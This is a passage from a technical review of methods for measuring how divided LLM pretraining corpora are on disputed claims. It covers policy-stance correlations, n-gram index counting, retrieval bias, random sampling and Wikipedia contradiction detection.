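| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 | 588 | −0.17 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Open foreign policy | 859 | 534 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
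| Liberal economic policy | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Expanded social welfare | 1,427 | 438 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Liberal society | 4,219 | 1,137 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The source's pretraining column is headed "Dolma2", and its counts appear to describe OLMo 2's mix, not Dolma 3. Their correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.99, whereas the study reports 0.956 for Dolma 3. The counts also leave out neutral documents, so the conflict probabilities apply only to documents that take a side.

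On the first view, a model should hedge most on law and order, migration and foreign policy, where the sides are nearly equal. But even on environmental protection, about one pair in three would conflict. Every value in the pretraining column is far above 0.095, the value for a nineteen-to-one split. Because the eight issues differ so little, they would be a weak test of whether hedging rises with disagreement.

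OLMo 2's answers matched its pretraining text on one issue but not on another. According to the earlier version of the study, the models were neutral on law and order after post-training, as expected from the divided text. On migration, they opposed restrictive policies even though the pretraining text was about equally divided. The fine-tuning data may explain this, since 87 documents opposed such policies and only 17 supported them. Two issues are too few for a firm conclusion, but the migration result shows how a baseline from pretraining text alone could mislead.

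The training stages differ more on environmental protection. Supporters outnumber opponents by 4 to 1 in the pretraining text, 18 to 1 in the preference data (which include rejected answers) and 34 to 1 in the fine-tuning data. The conflict probability falls from 0.32 in the pretraining text to 0.10 in the preference data and 0.06 in the fine-tuning data. Yet the net stances in the pretraining text and the preference data correlate at 0.99 across the eight issues. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can be almost perfect even when disagreement drops by two thirds.

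### What a match can and cannot identify

A correlation over eight issues is very uncertain. If 0.88 were the correlation for a single model and corpus, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. The weaker result for Pythia may be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that The Pile shapes its models less than other corpora do.

The way the issues are worded also makes a high correlation easy to obtain. Support is the left-wing position on four of them, such as environmental protection, and the right-wing position on the other four, such as restrictive migration policy. The text in the table leans left on all eight, so its net stance is positive for the first group and negative for the second. Any left-leaning model would show the same pattern, and one that took the left-wing side with equal strength on every issue would correlate with the table's net stances at 0.93.

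The average of 0.88 is therefore good evidence that models and text share a left-wing lean, but poor evidence that models lean more strongly on the same issues as the text. Scoring every issue so that a positive number means "left" would remove the difference between the two groups and test the second claim directly. The court study is less open to this objection because the OLMo models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the survey groups, even though Democrats also tend to favour the liberal side of the rulings.

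It is also hard to tell which corpus a model reflects. Suppose a model correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, and this corpus correlates at 0.96 with another one that the model never saw. The model's correlation with the unseen corpus must then be at least 0.71, which is just enough to be statistically significant with eight issues. A significant match is therefore guaranteed even though the developer never used that corpus. GPT-4o's match with Dolma suggests that Dolma is a usable stand-in, but for the same reason it does not show that OpenAI trained the model on similar text.

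A stand-in corpus can get the direction of stances right but the amount of disagreement wrong. Ceron and colleagues compared the strength of the stances in The Pile and Dolma 3 and found significant differences on five of the eight issues. For example, the conflict probability for expanded social welfare works out to 0.43 in The Pile and 0.36 in OLMo 2's pretraining mix. The gap is modest, but a baseline for hedging depends on the amount of disagreement.

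The classifiers are another source of doubt. In the court study, Llama-3-70B scored the documents and was also one of the eight models tested. If its opinions influenced the scores it gave, they would have raised its correlation with every corpus, as well as the correlations of other models with similar opinions. The hand-labelled sample limits this worry but doesn't remove it, since a rank correlation of 0.68 leaves room for consistent errors on some subjects.

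The policy study shows how much the choice of classifier can matter. Its earlier version used a weaker classifier, based on Llama 3.1 70B, and found that the pretraining corpora opposed an open foreign policy. The current version finds that they support it, by 792 documents to 559 in The Pile and 475 to 307 in RefinedWeb. The new classifier is the most likely reason, although the researchers also changed other parts of the method. The correlation across all issues only rose from 0.87 to 0.88, so someone who read only that figure would not have noticed that one of the eight signs had reversed. A count with the wrong sign would mislead anyone who used it to explain a model's answers on foreign policy, which is a good reason to correct for classifier error before using a count as a baseline.

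Even a perfect classifier would have left a mismatch between the statements put to the models and the documents on "open foreign policy". When the researchers read the material for the earlier version, they found that the statements were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were more often about wars, US trade policy and the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. Both fit the category, but they concern different claims. Xu and colleagues' narrower claims reduce this problem.

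### From direction to hedging

Both studies measured which side a model takes. In the court study, some prompts limited the answer to A or B, and the others limited it to yes, no, or a repetition of one of the options, so a model that would normally explain both sides had little chance to do so. The policy study's scores could show that a model's answers varied when a question was repeated, but not that a single answer was cautiously worded.

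Neither study shows that the pretraining text caused the models' stances. A left-leaning model and a left-leaning corpus may both reflect the opinions of people who write a lot in English, including those who wrote the post-training examples. Xu and colleagues looked for a link with post-training data and found none, but the test was weak because only 15 of the 32 rulings had relevant documents in the fine-tuning data and only 10 had any in the preference data. Controlled experiments, in which researchers change the training text and retrain the model, are better suited to establishing causes.

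The missing evidence is a study that measures both corpus disagreement and model hedging on the same claims. One search of the preprint server arXiv found no work relating corpus disagreement to hedging or to the entropy of a model's answers, though it could easily have missed some.

The nearest match was *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), which studies verbs that allow one grammatical construction and resist another. English speakers say "donate money to the museum" but rarely "donate the museum money". The researchers counted how often each verb occurs in the two constructions, using Dolma for OLMo and The Pile as a stand-in for other models' training text. They then calculated the share of the usual construction, which they could compare with how much less probability a model assigns to the unusual one. A study of hedging could use the same design, counting supporting and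 opposing documents and comparing their shares with how often a model hedges.

Some of the data for such a study already exists. Xu and colleagues collected 30 answers per ruling from each model, and they suggest that future research could measure uncertainty through the entropy of repeated answers. Comparing that entropy with the spread of document scores would show whether models' answers vary more on rulings where the documents disagree more. To find out whether the models also hedge more on those rulings, researchers would have to ask the questions again and allow free-form answers.

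## Exact-phrase counting with n-gram indexes

Instead of drawing a random sample, a researcher can search the whole corpus with an *n-gram index*, which returns how often an exact run of n tokens (an n-gram) occurs. The count takes a fraction of a second and is usually exact, but documents on opposite sides of a dispute often contain the same string, so the count can't always separate them.

### How a suffix array counts a phrase

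Several of these indexes use a *suffix array*. A suffix is the part of a text from a given word to the end, so a text of seven words has seven suffixes. To build the array, a program sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and records where each one starts. The table shows the result for the sentence "vaccines are safe and vaccines are tested", with the words numbered from 0 to 6.

| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
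|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | and vaccines are tested |
| 2 | 1 | are safe and vaccines are tested |
| 3 | 5 | are tested |
| 4 | 2 | safe and vaccines are tested |
| 5 | 6 | tested |
| 6 | 0 | vaccines are safe and vaccines are tested |
| 7 | 4 | vaccines are tested |

The suffix array is the middle column. The program doesn't need to store the suffixes, because it can look each one up in the text from its starting position.

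Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are always next to each other, so to count "vaccines are", the program only needs to find the first and last rows that begin with it. It starts in the middle, at row 4, which begins with "safe". "Safe" comes before "vaccines" alphabetically, so the program can ignore rows 1 to 4. The middle of the remaining rows is row 6, which matches. Row 5 doesn't match, so row 6 is the first match. A second search of the same kind finds that row 7 is the last, so the count is 7 − 6 + 1 = 2.

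This method, called binary search, halves the list at every step, so searching a trillion suffixes takes only about 40 steps. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) applied it to 5 trillion tokens from Dolma, RedPajama, The Pile and C4. The paper's search engine, also called infini-gram, stores each token in two bytes and each starting position in five. The index for RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes up about 10 terabytes, and a single machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. The older approach counted every phrase in advance, but for a corpus of this size, a table of five-token phrases alone would take up 28 terabytes.

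### Current indexes and their successors

Anyone can query the public indexes online. In June 2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* listed indexes for those four corpora and for the full training data of OLMo 2 (4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents). It listed none for Dolma 3, so a researcher studying Olmo 3 would have to build an index or substitute an older corpus. Published counts should name the index version. According to infini-gram's *Changelog* (2024), the developers added an index for Dolma 1.7 in June 2024 and planned to retire the Dolma 1.6 index in July, so anyone repeating an earlier count would probably be searching different text.

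Raw counts from different corpora are hard to compare because the corpora differ in size. The phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2.35 million times in RedPajama and, according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, 3.20 million times in DCLM, the collection that supplied OLMo 2's web pages. But DCLM is about three times as large, so the phrase occurs 1.7 times per million tokens in RedPajama and only 0.7 times per million in DCLM.

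*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a more compact successor. Its index is 44 per cent of the size of the text because it stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the program can work out the missing entries. Indexing 46 terabytes took 50 days on one machine. Searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for a very short string and 25 seconds for one of 1,000 characters. The public version covers web crawls up to July 2025 but doesn't support queries that combine several phrases.

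In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) used both kinds of index on 1.36 billion news articles that Common Crawl collected between August 2016 and April 2026. The collection is useful because it isolates one type of source and lets a researcher count a phrase year by year to see whether news coverage of a claim has changed. However, it is not the pretraining corpus of any particular model. The researchers deliberately kept duplicate articles, so an agency report printed by fifty newspapers counts fifty times.

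### Combining phrases with AND and OR

Infini-gram also accepts phrases joined by AND and OR. It groups the OR terms first, contrary to the usual convention, so "vaccine OR jab AND autism" finds either of the first two words near "autism". By default, the terms must be no more than 100 tokens apart, and the user can raise this limit to 1,000. A long article that discusses vaccines at the beginning and autism only at the end could still go uncounted.

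The results of AND queries are often estimates. If one of the terms occurs more than 50,000 times, the engine examines a random subset of the documents that contain it. Users can raise this threshold to 500,000, but many ordinary words occur more often than that. According to the documentation, a query such as "birds AND oil" can return zero because of this sampling.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, used these queries to count how often disease names occur near symptoms. They report that an OR group can hold at most four terms. Infini-gram matches tokens, and a tokenizer often gives a word different tokens depending on whether it has a capital letter or a space before it. To count every mention of one disease name, the researchers usually had to fill the whole group with four versions of it: lower case and initial capital, each with and without a leading space. Adding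 a synonym meant running more queries and, if they used AND, subtracting the overlaps between them.

Infini-gram mini avoids the problem of token boundaries because it matches characters, but it still treats "Vaccines" and "vaccines" as different strings.

Both engines count every occurrence of a phrase, so a blog post that repeats a slogan twenty times adds twenty to the count. Net stance and conflict probability, as usually calculated, count each document once. The Infini-News interface can group matches by article, but finding the total number of articles that contain a common phrase requires going through all the matches in batches.

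### Searching documents and tracing answers

What's In My Big Data, the tool that supplied the documents for the study of Supreme Court rulings, counts the documents that contain a word or phrase, and it accepts combined queries. Its search runs on Elasticsearch, a search engine whose index lists the documents that contain each word. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) applied the tool to ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes.

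A separate tool reads the entire corpus and counts whatever the researcher specifies, such as document lengths or web domains. The counts are exact if the list of possible values fits in memory. There are far too many ten-word phrases to fit, for example, so the tool replaces each phrase with a short code. Two phrases occasionally get the same code, which makes these counts slightly less accurate.

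The domain counts are a starting point for labelling source types. More than 12 per cent of RedPajama comes from the preprint server arXiv, so a researcher can label that share of the corpus with a single rule. In C4, even the most common domain supplies less than 0.05 per cent of the text. The tool cannot count domains in The Pile because that corpus does not record web addresses.

OLMoTrace starts at the other end, with a model's answer, and looks for matching training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a process of five steps:

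1. Find the longest passages in the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep those that are long or contain unusual words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge passages that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the conversation.

The first three steps, which require the most computation, took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. They ran over OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion training tokens, which include the text used in post-training.

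It is difficult to use OLMoTrace to find out where a model learned to hedge. The second step keeps only about one passage for every twenty tokens of the answer and favours rare words, so it would probably drop a stock phrase such as "there are different views on this". OLMoTrace also ranks documents by topic, so a document that asserts a claim and one that debunks it can score equally well. The developers warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer or supports it.

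### A query set for one disputed claim

Exact-phrase counts can measure stance badly, as the claim "vaccines cause autism" shows. Medical research has found no such link, but people still argue about it online. Suppose a researcher counts "vaccines cause autism" as support and "vaccines do not cause autism" as opposition, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. The table shows the results of these two queries on eight invented one-sentence documents.

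| Document | Label from the phrase | Actual stance |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism, whatever doctors say. | Support | Support |
| There is no evidence that vaccines cause autism. | Support | Oppose |
| Scientists have debunked the myth that vaccines cause autism. | Support | Oppose |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Support | Neutral |
| The senator said that vaccines cause autism. | Support | Neutral |
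| Vaccines do not cause autism. | Oppose | Oppose |
| The MMR jab made my son autistic. | Missed | Support |
| Autism is no more common in vaccinated children. | Missed | Oppose |

Phrase matching counts five documents as supporting and one as opposing, for a net stance of 0.67. A person reading the documents would count two as supporting and four as opposing, for a net stance of −0.33. The conflict probability is also wrong, at 0.28 instead of 0.44. The net stance has the wrong sign mainly because people who deny a claim usually have to state it first.

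The researcher can easily fix part of this. Every "no evidence that vaccines cause autism" contains the shorter phrase, so the researcher can count the longer phrase and move that number from support to opposition. Doing the same with "myth that vaccines cause autism" and dropping the question leaves two supporting documents and three opposing, a net stance of −0.2. In a real corpus, though, the list of such phrases has no obvious end. Writers also use "no credible evidence", "the discredited theory" and "little reason to believe", and some put the denial after the claim or in the next sentence.

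A better check is to read some of the matches. If 30 of 100 random matches assert the claim, then about 30 per cent of all matches probably do, give or take 9 percentage points. The matches have to be chosen at random because a suffix array lists them in alphabetical order of the words that follow the phrase, so the first hundred might all be copies of one article. The sample shows roughly how many matches don't assert the claim, but it can't show what the phrase missed in other documents.

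Missed wordings can matter a lot, even in technical text. In one of Jia and colleagues' medical questions, the symptom "throbbing headache" never occurred near the correct diagnosis, hypertensive emergency. When they added "pulsatile headache", "pounding headache" and "vascular headache", that diagnosis rose from fourth place to first. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to exact matching for code in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, since programmers often rename variables when they reuse others' code.

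*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. This search engine also finds phrases in which a word has been replaced, added or removed, and it searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. It measures similarity using *word vectors*, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. This works well for synonyms, but opposites also tend to appear in similar contexts. The engine gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. It also applies only a small penalty for adding common words that carry little information. Since "do" and "not" are both common, a search for "vaccines cause autism" might well return "vaccines do not cause autism". Such results would help a researcher collect documents on the subject, but not count how many take a particular side.

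Missed wordings distort the result most when one side expresses its view in more ways than the other. Suppose 1,000 documents support a claim and 1,000 oppose it. Half of the supporting documents use the same slogan, while the most common opposing phrase appears in only a tenth of the opposing documents. Searching for both phrases would find 500 supporting documents and 100 opposing ones, giving a net stance of 0.67 even though the corpus is evenly divided. Adding more opposing phrases would narrow the gap, but the result would then depend partly on how hard the researcher looked for each side's phrases.

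### Does familiar wording predict correct answers?

Phrase counts don't show stance, but they could still be informative because they measure how familiar a model is likely to be with a subject. A model may also hedge or make mistakes because a subject is unfamiliar. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether such counts predict *hallucination*, meaning a false or unsupported answer.

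The researchers built a suffix array over the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama-INCITE models and asked the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions questions from three datasets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain general knowledge questions, while CoQA contains questions about a passage given to the model. For each question, the researchers counted how often runs of one to five tokens and a set of key phrases chosen by GPT-4o appeared in the training text. They also counted short runs from the model's answer and, where possible, the whole answer.

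Counts alone were weak predictors of whether an answer was correct. For the general knowledge questions, counts of the question's wording had an AUROC of about 0.6. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the questions about a passage, counts of the question's wording did not help, but answers that were more common in the corpus were more often correct. Very common answers to general knowledge questions were often wrong, which the researchers attribute to memorised or formulaic text.

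The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better guide. The researchers trained classifiers to detect hallucinations, some using only this probability and others also using the counts. On test sets where half the answers were wrong, the best classifier with raw counts beat the best one without them by 0.5 percentage points on TriviaQA (78.1 per cent against 77.6) and by 1.6 points on CoQA. The gain on NQ-Open was 9 points, but accuracy there varied by a similar amount between runs.

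Even these gains may overstate the value of counting. The classifiers that used counts also received the probability that the model assigned to the question, which the simpler classifiers did not, so some of the improvement could have come from that probability. Comparing classifiers that differ only in whether they receive the counts would show how much the counts contribute.

Studies of hedging should record how much text discusses a claim as well as how divided that text is. A model might hedge on an obscure claim because its pretraining text includes only ten documents about it, even if all ten agree. But the weak results for hallucination suggest that phrase counts will be at best a rough measure of familiarity.

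### Where exact counts can be trusted

Exact counts work best when a short, standard name or number identifies the thing being counted, as with the diseases in Jia and colleagues' study. The researchers took 719 exam questions that each offered five diagnoses, and used a language model to extract five symptoms or other clinical details from each question. They then scored every diagnosis by how often it occurred in Dolma and how often it occurred near those details. Choosing by these scores gave the right answer 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 44.1 per cent for an OLMo model trained on Dolma and 20 per cent for guessing.

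The counts contain medical information, but the similar scores don't mean that the model used the same information in the same way. The two methods' correct answers overlapped on 24.8 per cent of the questions, compared with about 20.6 per cent if their successes had been unrelated. Most of the questions that at least one method got right were answered correctly by only one. Similarly, a corpus count could match a model's average rate of hedging without predicting which questions it hedges on.

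Dates are also suitable, because rival answers have the same form. If some documents say that an event happened in 1847 and others say 1848, a researcher can count "happened in 1847" and "happened in 1848" and expect to miss a similar share of each. Names are harder to compare. If the question is who invented the telephone, a search for "Bell" also finds church bells, while a search for "Alexander Graham Bell" misses every text that uses only his surname. The surname of Antonio Meucci, a rival candidate, is much more distinctive. Counting full names for both is fairer, though it still favours whichever man writers more often name in full. A sentence can also mention a name or date to reject it, so reading a sample of the matches is still worthwhile.

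N-gram indexes can also count stock hedging phrases. A researcher could count how often "critics argue" or "experts disagree" occurs within 100 tokens of "nuclear power", and compare this with other subjects of similar frequency. This would measure how often writers use such phrases near each subject, which is closer to the behaviour under study than a count of opinions. It would not show whether the hedge concerned safety, cost or something else.

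Exact-phrase counts do not reliably measure stance on open questions such as whether immigration lowers wages. Neither side has a standard wording, and a writer may argue a position for several pages without stating it in one sentence. Phrase searches can still collect documents for a person or classifier to read. A search for "immigration" near "wages" would find many relevant documents, but it would miss an article that refers only to "foreign workers" and "local pay". Semantic retrieval, which searches by meaning, can recover some of these.

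## Retrieval, sampling and the claims that stay unfound

A researcher who needs a more complete collection than an exact-phrase search provides can add keywords, search by meaning, or draw documents at random from the whole corpus. All three methods miss some documents, and the omissions can change the measured disagreement even if the researcher labels every collected document correctly.

### Keyword search

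A basic keyword search returns every document that contains a listed word or phrase, as in the study of Supreme Court rulings. If there are too many matches, a formula such as BM25 can rank them. BM25 gives a document a higher score if it uses the search words often, especially words that are rare in the collection, and adjusts for the document's length.

King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, report that people choose keywords "exceedingly poorly" and that their choices are usually biased. According to *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022), a second researcher, or the same one at another time, would probably write a very different list. Two counts of the same corpus could therefore differ only because they used different keyword lists.

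The two sides of a dispute often use different words, so searching for a word that one side prefers mostly finds that side's text. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 pages for legal abortion and 1,000 against, and "unborn child" appears in 50 of the first group and 400 of the second. A search for that phrase finds 450 pages, of which 89 per cent oppose legal abortion. Adding "reproductive rights" would bring in more of the other side, but the two biases cancel only if each side uses its own phrase about equally often. A word that both sides use, such as "abortion", is a safer starting point, though it returns many pages that don't discuss whether abortion should be legal.

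### Search by meaning

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To search a corpus, a program computes embeddings for the query and every passage, then ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. "Foreign workers" and "immigrants" have similar embeddings, so this method finds many documents that a keyword list would miss.

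The ranking also depends on the query's wording. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested five embedding models and BM25 on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries. The two queries in each pair were about the same story, but one was phrased as a left-leaning reader might put it and the other as a right-leaning reader might. For each query, the researchers subtracted the share of left-leaning articles in the top ten results from the share of right-leaning ones.

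With all six methods, right-leaning queries returned more right-leaning articles than left-leaning queries did. The gap was small, at 0.02 to 0.05, where 0.05 is equivalent to swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in every 40 results. On about 2,500 real questions from Reddit, the gap among relevant articles was 0.07 to 0.20, equivalent to swapping up to about one article in ten. Those questions differed in subject as well as in politics, so the range of 0.02 to 0.05 is a better estimate of the effect of wording alone.

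*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) found a similar effect with some 3,200 contentious questions, most of which had one supporting and one opposing answer. The results shifted towards support when the query was the supporting answer, and towards opposition when it was the opposing answer. Even when the query was the original question, one-sided result lists were more often supporting than opposing. This last finding is weaker evidence of bias, because the corpora may hold more supporting text. Tang and colleagues avoided that problem by balancing their articles.

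Searching with wordings from both sides and pooling the results should reduce the bias. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) lists paired instructions that a researcher could borrow, such as "Retrieve arguments in favor of" and "Retrieve arguments against". Pooling search methods helps too. In Chen and Choi's tests, the top five passages from the best method covered every perspective on only about 40 per cent of questions. The combined top 100 from four methods, searching a large snapshot of the web, did so on 89 per cent. Some of that gain may be spurious, because a language model judged which passages expressed which view, and one mistaken match among hundreds of passages was enough to count a view as covered.

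Even when a query is worded neutrally, the embedding model's own factual knowledge can influence the ranking, because such models are usually built on language models that already contain a good deal of it. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight such models pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they contained. They also measured how much more probability each underlying language model assigned to the usual answer than to the alternative. The larger that difference, the higher the sentence with the usual answer tended to rank, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. If a few documents credit an invention to a little-known rival, they may therefore rank below those that credit the famous inventor, and a researcher who reads only the top results would underestimate the disagreement. The test used short artificial sentences,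 so the size of the effect in ordinary web pages is uncertain.

A document's form also affects whether it is retrieved. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) describes biases towards short passages, passages with the relevant words near the beginning, literal matches and repetition. A short post that repeats a slogan could therefore outrank a long article that argues the opposite case in its own words.

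The top 1,000 results are the documents most similar to the query, not a random sample of the documents on a claim. A researcher could instead sample at random from all the documents above a similarity threshold. That sample would represent the documents above the threshold but miss those below it, and it is hard to choose a threshold that works for every question.

In *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis*, Rangreji, Zhong and Field (2026) compared seven ways of choosing 1,000 documents from collections of about 171,000. They recommend searching by meaning, alone or combined with keywords, over keywords alone or random selection. But the methods that produced the most relevant themes also tended to produce the least varied ones. They did not measure stance, so it is only a guess that the lost variety would include dissenting views. If it does, a search that does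 better on relevance, the usual standard, could give a worse estimate of disagreement.

### Random samples and rare subjects

A uniform random sample gives every document the same chance of selection, so no choice of words can favour one side. Its weakness is size. If one document in 100,000 discusses a claim, a sample of 500,000, the number drawn for the study of policy issues, will contain on average

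500,000 × 1/100,000 = 5 documents.

The actual number would usually be between 1 and 10. Five documents are too few to estimate reliably how divided the text is. If the corpus is evenly split, all five will take the same side about 6 per cent of the time, giving a conflict probability of 0 instead of 0.5. Estimating the support share to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 documents that take a side, which means sampling at least 38.5 million documents. Yet the claim is not obscure, since the pool of 9.7 billion documents behind Dolma 3 would contain about 97,000 documents on it.

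In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) randomly sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma to estimate how much extremist speech it contains. Four language models classified the documents, using three definitions of extremism separately and then together. GPT-4o mini then rechecked every document they flagged. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 of the texts that Gemma 4, one of the four models, had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed.

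With the combined definition, Gemma 4 picked out 390 documents, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 217 of them. Of the 30 that Mattheis read, ten contained extremist narratives and six contained hate speech without such narratives. Taking about half of the confirmed documents as genuine, the researchers estimated roughly 100 in the sample, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents apart from code, so about 2.5 million of them would be genuine at that rate. Even if the researchers had overcounted tenfold, there would be hundreds of thousands.

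The researchers call this a lower bound because they could not check the documents that the models had rejected. If the models missed 50 extremist documents, or about 1 in every 4,000 rejected, a check of 1,000 rejected documents would have a 78 per cent chance of finding none. Llama 3 picked out far more documents than Gemma 4, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 280 of them, so Gemma 4 missed at least 63 documents that would have passed the recheck. Many of those may not have been extremist, since Mattheis rejected about half of the confirmed texts she read.

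### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Researchers can get around the shortage of relevant documents by drawing statements at random, then searching the corpus for anything that contradicts each one. Semnani and colleagues used this method to estimate how often Wikipedia contradicts itself.

They define a statement as inconsistent if any set of documents in the corpus refutes it, and that set may need to contain more than one document. For example, one article dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. Another says that the oldest known sentence comes from a seal in the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that seal to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century BC. The contradiction with the first article appears only when a reader combines the other two.

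Under this definition, one refutation proves that a statement is inconsistent, but proving it consistent would require checking the whole encyclopedia. A search that stops at the first supporting passage is therefore likely to miss disagreement. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking systems, the researchers estimated that 7.3 per cent of the claims labelled as supported by Wikipedia were contradicted elsewhere in the encyclopedia.

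To check a statement, the CLAIRE system uses a language model to search Wikipedia by meaning, in up to ten steps. Each query returns 15 passages, and the model uses what it has found to choose the next query. It can also request an explanation of a technical term or a comparison of people and places with similar names. It then scores the statement from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and people check the statements that it flags. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7 per cent more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with the search tools of their choice, which suggests that finding the conflicting passage is a large part of the work.

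For the main estimate, the researchers drew 700 statements at random from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44, and manual checks confirmed 23, which is 3.3 per cent of the sample, give or take 1.7 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence.

The figure is a lower bound because nobody checked the other 656 statements in the same way. If CLAIRE missed the conflicting passage, the statement counted as consistent. The margin of 1.7 points covers only the sampling error from drawing these 700 statements and doesn't account for contradictions that CLAIRE missed. If CLAIRE found only half of them, the true rate would be about 6.6 per cent. The bottom of the interval, 1.6 per cent, is a minimum that also allows for sampling error.

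The researchers also tested CLAIRE on WikiCollide, a set of 955 statements that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. Its AUROC on the test half was 75.1 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. This score confirms that CLAIRE makes many mistakes, but it doesn't measure what share of the contradictions CLAIRE found among the 700 random statements. To build WikiCollide, the researchers filtered 89,300 statements down to those that looked likely to be inconsistent, so the set is probably harder than a random selection. For the same reason, the 34.7 per cent of WikiCollide statements that are inconsistent is not an estimate of the rate in Wikipedia.

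The annotators also used CLAIRE's findings when they labelled WikiCollide. If neither the filter nor CLAIRE found a conflicting passage, the annotators probably would not have known about it, and missing it would not lower the system's score.

More than half of the contradictions in WikiCollide are numerical:

| Type | Share of the 331 inconsistent statements |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by one unit | 23.0% |
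| Larger differences in numbers | 31.7% |
| Logical contradictions | 17.5% |
| Different definitions | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Mistaken people, organisations or places | 6.0% |
| Different categories | 2.1% |
| Locations | 1.2% |

Most of these look like slips an editor could correct, such as giving the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29 when he was 34.

Semnani and colleagues also give figures by subject, from 17.7 per cent for history down to 5.6 per cent for mathematics. All the figures they discuss are above the overall rate of 3.3 per cent, which is suspicious because an overall rate is an average of the rates for its parts. The appendix describes the figures as covering "potentially inconsistent claims", which suggests that they include flagged statements that people had not confirmed. It does not give the number of statements behind each percentage,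 and the percentages could even be each subject's share of all flagged statements. They therefore cannot be used as rates of contradiction in history or mathematics.

### Measuring rival answers by retrieval

Retrieval can also show which of several answers is most common in a corpus. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested whether the right answers in exams are more prevalent than the wrong ones. For each question, they joined the options into a single query, such as "Paris Tallinn Antananarivo", retrieved the five closest passages, and assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. If three of the five were assigned to "Paris", that option's prevalence was 0.6.

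The query left out the question because its wording can reveal the answer. For example, the word "France" would bring up passages about Paris and make Paris seem more prevalent than it is. With Wikipedia as the corpus, always choosing the most prevalent option correctly answered 34.0 per cent of the general science questions, 9 percentage points better than guessing. On one of the two sets of biopsychology questions, the advantage was only 0.9 points.

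Right answers tended to be more common than wrong ones in Wikipedia and textbooks, but not consistently in BEIR, a larger collection that includes news and forum posts. A researcher who used Wikipedia as a stand-in for a whole pretraining corpus could therefore rank the answers incorrectly.

The method suits questions with several rival answers, but it measures how close passages are to an option, and a passage can be close to an answer without endorsing it. It also assigns every passage to one of the options, even if the passage is relevant to none. Leaving the question out of the search query creates a further problem for a study of disagreement, because passages about Alexander Graham Bell's work with deaf students would count towards Bell as inventor of the telephone. Searching with the question but no answer, then reading the passages to see whom they credit, would measure disagreement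 more directly. Five passages are also too few to detect a minority view reliably. Zotos and colleagues found that retrieving more did not change their measure of prevalence, but an answer that appears in 5 per cent of the relevant passages would be missing from a random five about 77 per cent of the time.

### Estimating what a search missed

*Recall* is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds. Calculating it exactly would require knowing how many relevant documents exist, so researchers have to estimate it.

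One method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology. Biologists mark some of the fish in a lake, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. In a corpus, two different searches replace the two catches. If the first finds n₁ relevant documents, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

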